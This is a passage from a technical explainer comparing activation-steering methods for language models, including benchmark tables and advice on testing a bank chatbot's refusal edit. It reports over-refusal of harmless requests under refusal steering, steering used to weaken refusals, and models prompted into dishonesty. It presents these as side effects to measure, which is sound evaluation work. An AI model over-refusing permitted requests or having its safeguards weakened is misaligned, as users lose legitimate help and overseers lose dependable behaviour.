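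Editing only the prompt doesn't necessarily hurt performance. Bao and colleagues added their trained vectors to only the first two and last two prompt tokens. The table gives their AxBench scores at one layer of each model. The first three rows show results from training with the ordinary objective of making the wanted answers more likely, and the next two show results from training on preference pairs.

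| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | Not tested |
| Vector on every token | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Vector on every token, preference pairs | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens, preference pairs | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

The prompt-only vectors beat LoReFT's scores on both Gemma models, although those scores came from AxBench's original experiments. The best prompt-only vector also beat prompting on Qwen.

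Vectors added only to prompt tokens also did less damage. Bao and colleagues tested Qwen on a small version of GSM8K while steering it toward an unrelated concept. Accuracy fell from 97% to 7% with a vector on every token and to 79% with a vector on four prompt tokens, both trained on preference pairs. Prompting for the concept left accuracy at 93%. Moving an existing vector to the prompt may not work as well as training one for that placement, because the best directions for the two placements differ.

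These vectors are the baseline that any edit with a changing direction has to beat.

### Matching clusters of activations

*IDEEA* has the simplest way to vary the direction, since it needs no gradient descent. For each attention head it edits, it splits the activations with the wanted behavior into two to six clusters and does the same for those without it. It then pairs each unwanted cluster with one wanted cluster and stores the difference between their centers.

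Suppose the unwanted clusters lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the wanted ones at (0, 3) and (6, 3). If the clusters are equally large, the difference of means is (1, 3). Adding it moves the unwanted clusters to (1, 3) and (5, 3), so neither reaches a wanted cluster. Pairing the clusters in order gives two directions, (0, 3) and (2, 3), which move both onto wanted clusters. The opposite pairing does too, but its directions, (6, 3) and (−4, 3), differ much more. *IDEEA* chooses the pairing whose directions agree most, because all of them should represent the same concept.

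For a new input, one version uses the nearest cluster's direction. The other uses the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the current activation, to preserve as much of the activation's meaning as possible.

The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score was the rate of true answers multiplied by the rate of informative ones, since a model can avoid falsehoods by refusing to answer. Across six models, the perpendicular version improved this score by an average of 34.2% over no steering. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which adds one difference of means at each selected head, improved it by 16.2%. On Llama 2 7B, 31% of the answers were refusals with ITI, compared with 8% with *IDEEA*.

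ITI and *IDEEA* used the same examples, and neither trained its directions for their effect on the answers. *IDEEA*'s gain over ITI therefore shows that several extracted directions can be better than one, but a trained vector might match it. The advantage also depends on where the constant vector is added. On Llama 2 7B, adding a difference of means to the residual stream scored 0.757, close to *IDEEA*'s 0.785 and well above ITI's 0.509.

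In a test of changing political stance, the unedited Llama 3 8B turned 12% of left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones. A constant vector in the residual stream raised this to 46%, and *IDEEA* raised it to 51%. The uncertainty on both steered results is large enough that the difference between them could be due to chance.

The method did worse when it was made more flexible. Letting each input combine any unwanted cluster with any wanted one lowered the TruthfulQA score on all six models compared with the nearest-cluster version. Letting the number of clusters vary between heads lowered it further. This fits the general concern about overfitting, even though the method doesn't use gradient descent.

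### Predicting the vector with a small network

Parekh and colleagues worked with LLaVA-v1.5, a model that reads images as well as text. For each training input, they appended a good response and a bad one and recorded the activation at the last token of each. The difference, z, is a steering vector made for that input. Nobody knows the right response to a new input in advance, so they trained a small network, f, to predict z from the activation at the end of the prompt. The training minimizes the average of

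|z − f(h)|².

When the model answers, the code adds a multiple of f(h) to every generated token.

The constant baseline is the average of all the vectors z, which is the constant that minimizes the same squared error used to train the network. In that sense, it is as well trained as the network. But squared error measures how closely an edit matches the recorded differences, not how well it changes the answers, and nobody trained a constant vector directly on the desired responses.

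The safety test used images containing harmful or sensitive requests. In the table, the unsafe score is the share of answers that a safety classifier flagged, averaged over a range of thresholds. Referral is the share of legal, financial and health questions on which the model recommended consulting an expert.

| Method | Unsafe score (lower is better) | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.276 | 25.0% |
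| Average of all vectors | 0.161 | 32.9% |
| Average, using refusal responses only | 0.089 | 27.6% |
| Predicted vector | 0.082 | 39.5% |

The predicted vector did well on both kinds of request, while each constant vector did well on one and less well on the other. The margins are small, though. On the roughly 75 test questions about legal, financial and health matters, the number of answers containing a referral differed by about five between the predicted vector and the average of all vectors.

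The clearest gain was on questions about whether an object appears in an image. The right answer is "yes" for half of them and "no" for the rest, so the vector toward the right answer tends to reverse between the two groups, and averaging cancels much of it. On the hardest set of questions, accuracy was 77.0% without steering, 76.2% with the average vector and 79.2% with predicted vectors. Vectors made with knowledge of the right answer reached 83.4%, so the network recovered only part of the possible gain.

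A trained constant vector would be an especially useful comparison here. It might make the frozen model rely more on the image, even though it can't by itself push toward "yes" on some images and "no" on others.

### Generating the vector from a description

In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained one network to produce vectors for thousands of behaviors. It is called a hypernetwork because its output serves as parameters for another model. The network takes a description, such as "use C++ syntax", and produces a vector to add to every token's activation at one layer.

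The hypernetwork is a copy of the language model without its later layers. In the best version, it also attends to the frozen model's activations on the user's prompt, so the same description can produce different vectors for different prompts. Training adjusts only the hypernetwork to make AxBench's example answers more likely. The largest run used about 16,000 descriptions with 72 example answers each.

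A simpler version, called "no context", takes only the description as input and therefore produces one constant vector per behavior. It is trained on the same data as the full method, so comparing the two is the most direct test of a changing direction among the learned maps. The table compares both versions with the separately trained RePS vectors at layer 20, using concepts from training and new instructions.

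| Source of the vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork, description only | 0.512 | 0.751 |
| Hypernetwork, description and prompt text | 0.547 | 0.842 |
| Hypernetwork, description and activations | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Constant vector trained for each concept with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

Access to the prompt's activations raised the scores by 0.23 and 0.34, which is good evidence that varying the vector helps at a single layer. But the description-only network has to compress thousands of vectors into one set of weights, and it did worse than RePS vectors trained one concept at a time. The gain over those RePS vectors is smaller, at 0.14 and 0.20. Using constant vectors at every layer may narrow it further, since Heyman and Vandeputte's scored 1.05 on Gemma 2 9B. These figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between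 them are weak evidence.

The stronger reason to use a hypernetwork is that it can handle a new behavior without more training. On 500 descriptions not used in training, the best version scored 0.608 and 0.934, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. Its score on such descriptions rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training descriptions, so each further improvement requires many more of them. A hypernetwork would rarely be worth training for a single edit.

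The vectors are also harder to interpret. In the best version, vectors for different concepts often resembled each other when their prompts shared a template. A vector may therefore contain information about the prompt's wording as well as the concept.

### Moving the activation along a learned flow

FLAS replaces the single jump from h to h + v with a learned flow. A network computes a velocity from the current activation. FLAS moves the activation a short distance at that velocity, then repeats both steps several times. Because the velocity depends on the activation, the path can curve, and the total change can have a different direction for each starting point.

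An exact flow along a single line can't swap the values −2 and +2, because the two points would have to pass through each other. With a second dimension, they can move around each other. For example, the velocity (−y, x) at each point (x, y) carries (2, 0) and (−2, 0) around a circle, so they swap places after half a turn. A flow could therefore reverse a stance if it can use at least one direction besides the stance itself.

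Each step requires another evaluation of the network, and errors in the velocity can accumulate. To show that the extra computation is worthwhile, an experiment would have to compare the flow with a constant vector trained on the same examples, and preferably also with a one-step map of the same size.

### Feedback from a local linear model

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) calculate an edit from the model's weights. At each layer, they take a unit difference-of-means direction v and choose a target β for the component v·h. Adding (β − v·h)v would reach the target at that layer, but later layers might amplify or shrink the change.

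To account for this, they approximate each layer by a matrix of slopes, called its Jacobian, at the average activation for the wanted behavior. A standard tool from control theory, the linear quadratic regulator, then works backward from the last layer. It finds a matrix K for each layer that balances two costs, the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the edits. The resulting edit is

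h + (β − v·h)Kv.

Suppose an activation is 3 below its target and the next layer doubles any deviation. The total penalty is the square of the final deviation plus the square of the edit, weighted equally. Without an edit, the activation ends up 6 below its target, and the penalty is 36. Adding 6 after the doubling removes the deviation, but the penalty is still 36 because of the size of the edit. The best choice is to add 3, which leaves a deviation of 3 and a penalty of 9 + 9 = 18.

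The experimenters compute K once for each layer and reuse it for every prompt. The direction Kv is therefore fixed, and only the strength depends on the activation. Although the calculation uses a full matrix, the edit has the same form as CLAS and needs no gradient descent. Reusing K is a rough approximation in some layers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the Jacobians for different prompts in Gemma 2 2B had a similarity of about 0.8 in early and late layers, but only about 0.5 in middle layers, even for related prompts.

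In Llama 3 8B, the feedback method reduced toxic continuations from 5.1% to 0.1%, with MMLU accuracy at 67%, compared with 66% before steering. A constant extracted vector reduced toxic continuations to 0.6% but lowered MMLU accuracy to 48%. A simpler controller with the same targets but no model of the layers reduced toxic continuations to 0.7%, so modeling the layers probably helped.

The benefit for truthfulness varied by model. In Llama 3 8B, the two controllers scored almost the same on TruthfulQA (63.6 and 63.0). In Qwen2.5-32B, the full method scored 84.7, compared with 78.5 for the simpler controller and 55.3 without steering, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 83% to 75%. Skifstad and colleagues didn't compare their method with a constant vector trained on truthful answers, only with other training-free or separately fitted edits, so the results don't show that feedback is necessary.

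### Replacing a concept with a nonlinear decoder

LEACE can leave nonlinear traces of a concept behind. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use two networks to remove these as well. An encoder turns the activation h into a code z, and a decoder reconstructs h from z and the concept's value c. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ × dependence between z and c.

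The decoder receives c separately, so z doesn't need to contain it, and the second term penalizes z if it does. To change the concept, the experimenter gives the decoder a new value, c′.

For example, suppose activations are (t, 0) without the concept and (t, |t|) with it, where t represents everything else. The encoder can keep t, and the decoder can return whichever form c′ requires. Together they add the concept by turning (1, 0) into (1, 1) and (−2, 0) into (−2, 2). No affine map can do this for all t, because |t| is not affine in t.

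Simai and colleagues prove that the replacement is exact if reconstruction is perfect, z is independent of c and some further conditions hold. Real concepts often violate one of these conditions, that the concept must be independent of everything else in the activation. For instance, someone's stance on a tax is rarely independent of their other political views. Like ACE, the decoder sets a concept to a chosen value, so to turn each stance into its opposite, the experimenter must first determine which stance the model has.

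When a model writes text, small reconstruction errors can build up from token to token. Simai and colleagues therefore add only the difference between two reconstructions:

h + β(d(z, c′) − d(z, c)),

where d is the decoder and β is the steering strength. Errors that are the same in both reconstructions cancel.

They used this to reduce toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B, training the two networks on activations labeled toxic or nontoxic. Stronger edits make a continuation drift from its prompt, so they compared the methods at strengths that kept the text about equally on topic. Each cell gives toxicity, then perplexity.

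| Method | Gentle edit | Strong edit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | 0.076 / 4.03 | 0.029 / 6.60 |
| Matching means and covariances | 0.078 / 3.94 | 0.018 / 7.66 |
| Nonlinear decoder | 0.074 / 3.81 | 0.018 / 6.86 |

Without an edit, toxicity was 0.163 and perplexity was 3.44. For a gentle edit, a constant vector could produce nearly all of the reduction in toxicity. The decoder had a clearer advantage for a strong edit, though its text was slightly less fluent than the text produced with the constant vector.

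The constant vector was again extracted rather than trained, and it acted on the final layer, so no later layers could vary its effect. It still came close to the nonlinear method. A constant vector trained at an earlier layer, with nontoxic continuations as the target answers, would be a much harder baseline to beat.

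## Testing the edit and its side effects

Few published experiments compare a state-dependent edit with a well-trained constant vector on new messages. The bank can run this comparison on its own chatbot and use published benchmarks to help decide which kinds of damage to look for.

### Which messages to test

The bank requires the model to refuse at least 95% of messages in the target set and at most 2% of the rest. To check both limits, the bank needs to test several kinds of message and score each kind separately.

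| Messages | Example | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| New target requests | "Should I move my savings into gold?" | Decline |
| Reworded targets | The same request in slang, in Spanish or with spelling mistakes | Decline |
| Near misses with the same words | "What is a gold fund?" | As before |
| Near misses with the same form | "Should I move my appointment to Friday?" | As before |
| Ordinary messages | "How do I reset my password?" | As before |
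| Unfamiliar harmless messages | A school mathematics problem | As before |
| Later turns | Any of these, after ten earlier exchanges | As in its own row |

Some of the longer conversations should contain an earlier refusal, since it stays in the context and could make the next refusal more likely.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behavior changes 67 behaviors. It points out that a side effect can show up only when the affected behavior has a chance to appear. If the edit makes the chatbot reluctant to compare two savings accounts, questions about passwords won't reveal the reluctance.

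### Which edits to compare

The comparison should include the unedited model, a prompt, a trained constant vector, a gated constant vector and any more complex edit the bank is considering. Each method should get the same number of attempts and the same training messages, including harmless ones paired with the original model's answers. If the bank tries 50 combinations of layer, strength and threshold for the gated vector, it should try 50 settings for the constant vector and 50 versions of the prompt, which a language model can write.

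The bank should split its messages into three groups, one for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. For example, *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) chooses the steering strength on separate calibration data and keeps it fixed for every later test.

A weaker edit usually does less damage, so comparing each method at a single strength can be unfair. It is better to adjust both edits on the second group until they decline the same share of near misses, say 2%, and then compare how many target requests they decline. If the constant vector declines 94% and the gated one 95%, the gate probably isn't worth building. If the constant vector declines only 70%, the gate has clearly helped. (Another training method might still find a better constant vector, so this doesn't rule them all out.)

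For a more complex edit, the bank can also check whether it matters that the change varies between messages. It can replace each message's change with the average across messages, as suggested for CLAS, or give each message the change computed for a different one. If either version works as well as the original, the edit didn't need to depend on the input.

### Why most of a gate's interventions can be mistakes

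Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. A gate that catches 95% of them and wrongly fires on 3% of the rest acts on 95 harmful requests and 297 harmless ones, so about three quarters of its interventions are mistakes. In a test with 100 requests of each kind, the same gate would act on 95 harmful requests and 3 harmless ones, so only about 3% of its interventions would be mistakes.

The gate would have to fire on fewer than 1% of harmless requests for mistakes to make up less than half of the interventions. Confirming such a low rate requires a large keep set. If a gate never fires on 100 harmless requests, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 harmless requests without a mistake.

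A mistaken intervention matters only if it makes the answer worse. A constant vector intervenes on all 10,000 requests, so comparing it with a gate requires counting unwanted refusals and other damaged answers instead of interventions.

### PatchBench: refusals around a known failure

*PatchBench* measures damage to near misses. For each of eight models, it contains 50 harmful requests that the model actually answered, 400 in total. A language model wrote 29 neighbors for each request. Nineteen are harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. The other ten are harmless: five have the same form as the request, and five reuse its alarming words.

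The main experiment tested four refusal edits (a constant vector, CAST, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer) on Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. AdaSteer computes separate strengths for a vector that promotes refusal and one that counteracts it. The table gives averages over the four models. Harmful prompts include the original requests, and the last column is in percentage points.

| Edit | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbors not refused | Change in MMLU accuracy |
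|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | |
| Constant vector | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |

The model refused more harmful prompts with the constant vector than with any other edit, but it also refused nearly half of the harmless neighbors. All three state-dependent edits did less damage. The average ranking stayed the same when a different language model wrote the neighbors.

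CAST used the same refusal vector at the same strength as the constant edit, so the difference between them comes mainly from the gate. The gate reduced refusals of harmless neighbors from 48.5% to 19.7%, but it also reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 18 percentage points. A weaker constant vector might have produced a similar tradeoff.

Results on a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, make this more plausible. The model refused about 5% of harmless neighbors with either the constant vector or CAST, but it refused 62.5% of harmful prompts with the constant vector and only 44.6% with CAST. With AlphaSteer, it refused the largest share of both harmful prompts (79.7%) and harmless neighbors (25.2%). The methods' ranking by harmless neighbors refused was almost the reverse of their average ranking on the smaller models.

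General tests can miss this damage. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.07 points but raised the refusal rate on harmless neighbors from 3% to 29%. Results can also differ between the two kinds of near miss. On the same model, AlphaSteer refused most harmless prompts that had the same form as a harmful request, but few that only shared its words.

The methods had unequal data. The constant vector came from 100 harmless prompts with refusing and compliant endings, while AlphaSteer and AdaSteer computed their refusal vectors from 1,500 of the benchmark's own training prompts. The experiment also didn't test a trained constant vector or prompting. So it shows that selective edits can do less damage than one extracted vector, but not that repairing the damage requires a state-dependent edit.

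### What 23 steering methods break

Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of side effects with 15 metrics. They used 23 methods to make Gemma 2 2B and 9B express chosen concepts, such as those in AxBench. Most methods covered 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each.

One metric measures how clearly the answer expresses the concept, and 11 measure side effects. These cover fluency, relevance to the instruction, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, following precise instructions, jailbreaks, false refusals, truthfulness and two kinds of social bias. The other three measure how well steering carries over to other languages, how many examples it needs and how much the choice of examples matters. Yang and colleagues combine the side effects by dividing each change by the metric's range and averaging the results, so 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

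Prompting best balanced expressing the concept with limiting side effects. Trained activation edits generally came next, and extracted ones last. The strongest activation edit, PSR at every layer, raised concept expression by 1.20 and 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Prompting's position hardly depended on weighting the metrics equally. In more than 99.8% of a million random weightings, no other method expressed the concept more strongly with fewer side effects. When the weights favored only a few metrics, this share was 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

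Whether an edit depends on the model's state is separate from whether it is trained, because some trained edits are constant. The next table gives results for 50 concepts on English instructions. Each cell shows the gain in concept expression, then the losses in relevance and fluency, all on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Edit | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.96 / 0.11 / 0.01 | 1.08 / 0.04 / 0.04 |
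| Difference of means | Constant, one layer | 0.31 / 0.27 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.38 / 0.14 |
| RePS | Constant, one layer | 0.92 / 0.48 / 0.17 | 1.39 / 0.66 / 0.14 |
| PSR | Computed strength, one layer | 0.78 / 0.59 / 0.38 | 1.22 / 0.33 / 0.14 |
| PSR | Computed strength, all layers | 1.31 / 0.48 / 0.07 | 1.41 / 0.20 / 0.10 |
| HyperSteer | Learned map, one layer | 0.79 / 0.34 / 0.16 | 1.25 / 0.44 / 0.09 |
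| FLAS | Learned flow, one layer | 1.06 / 0.67 / 0.15 | 1.15 / 0.41 / 0.18 |

Computing the strength did not reliably reduce damage at one layer. On the smaller model, the constant RePS vector expressed the concept more strongly than PSR and did less damage. On the larger model, PSR lost only half as much relevance as the constant vector, but it also expressed the concept somewhat less. PSR at every layer did much better, but the suite has no constant vector trained at every layer for comparison.

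The choice of layer may also have favored some methods. Yang and colleagues put all the single-layer edits at layer 20, partly because HyperSteer, FLAS and single-layer PSR had used that layer before. The ranking of RePS and PSR also changed with the amount of data. With only 24 examples per concept on the larger model, RePS improved the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by 0.58 and single-layer PSR by 0.47, but PSR had the slightly larger gain with the full data. The bank should therefore compare methods using about as many examples as it will have.

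When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, most methods still produced text that expressed the concept, but on the smaller model, 11 of the 13 methods lost more relevance than in English. Single-layer PSR kept 82% and 93% of its improvement in the combined score on the two models, compared with 57% and 76% for RePS. HyperSteer kept about as much as RePS, and FLAS kept less, so not every state-dependent edit has this advantage.

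### Does a gate or threshold reduce damage?

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared edits with and without a CAST gate. They steered three models toward weaker refusal, fewer hallucinations or less bias, and measured unintended changes across 18 datasets. Some of their five edits add a constant vector, and others remove a direction.

Choosing the layer and strength only for their effect on the target behavior often more than doubled the side effects, compared with first ruling out settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. When weakening refusal, adding a gate kept the stronger effect and brought side effects back near the lower level. For bias, the gate fired too often because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it. Even with a gate, steering Llama 3.1 8B to reduce one kind of hallucination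 made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

Thresholds can also help in long conversations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that made them dishonest or dismissive, then tried to undo the effect. One edit adds a constant vector. Another reflects a token's component along the steering direction around a threshold, but only if it is below the threshold. With a threshold of 4, a component of 1 becomes 7, one of 3.9 becomes 4.1, and one of 6 stays the same. A third edit moves every component below the threshold to a fixed target.

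All three edits largely restored honesty and compassion. The constant vector lowered scores the most on MMLU and two tests of general answer quality. It also caused the most repetition in conversations of five or ten turns with Llama, and made the ten-turn conversations less coherent. The unsteered model also repeated itself more in longer conversations, so a test for repetition needs an unsteered conversation of the same length for comparison. The fixed-target edit still lowered Llama's general performance when used to steer toward honesty, because many tokens in ordinary prompts fell near or below the threshold.

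These results favor state-dependent edits, but the constant vector was again extracted. In Herbster and colleagues' tests on a separate benchmark, MASK, the two threshold edits raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% with one and 75.5% with the other. They did not test the constant vector on MASK, so the result doesn't show whether the thresholds were responsible for the improvement.

### Scores that can mislead

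Choosing the strength on the test questions makes an edit look better than it is. Suppose 14 strengths all have a true success rate of 50%, and the experimenter tries each on 20 questions. If the results were independent, the best strength would appear to succeed almost 70% of the time. In practice, experimenters test every strength on the same questions, so the gain from luck is usually smaller, but it tends to grow with the number of settings. This can favor gated edits, which also have a threshold and a layer to choose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose each method's strength on the evaluation prompts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reduces the problem with cross-validation, which chooses settings on some prompts and checks them on others.

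In Yang and colleagues' suite, the judge of concept expression is told to ignore grammar and coherence, so a string of pirate words can receive full marks for "pirate". Separate scores for relevance and fluency are meant to catch this, but whether they do depends on how the scores are combined. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* takes the ordinary average of a concept score and a coherence score, so an answer with full marks for the concept and none for coherence gets half marks, the same as a fluent answer that ignores the concept. The harmonic mean would give both answers zero. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) instead has its judge count an answer as a success only if it contains the concept and is coherent and relevant.

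Broken text can also be scored as safe. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), strong steering made outputs so degenerate that few counted as harmful, even though the model wasn't refusing. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that very strong steering nearly always moved the model's log-odds in the intended direction but often made its answers incoherent or irrelevant. *PatchBench* has the reverse problem on harmless prompts, where any answer that isn't a refusal counts as preserved, even if it makes no sense.

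An automatic judge also needs checking against human judgments. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), the judge of false refusals agreed with a human on 248 of 250 answers. The judge in *PatchBench* agreed with the human majority on 92.6% of 202 answers, but it labeled 4 of 124 compliant answers (about 3%) as refusals. That error rate is higher than the 2% refusal rate the bank would accept on its keep set, so the bank should have a person read every keep-set answer the judge marks as a refusal, and a sample of the others.

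Finally, a single average over the target and keep sets can favor the wrong edit. In the example with 10,000 requests, a model that never refuses gives the right kind of answer 99% of the time. If the gate determines every refusal, the gated model scores only 97%, even though it stops 95 of the 100 harmful requests. The ranking can also depend on how many prompts of each kind the test contains. *PatchBench* has twice as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. Averaged over all prompts, the constant vector scores 77% and CAST 75%, but giving the two kinds equal weight puts CAST ahead, 76% to 71%.
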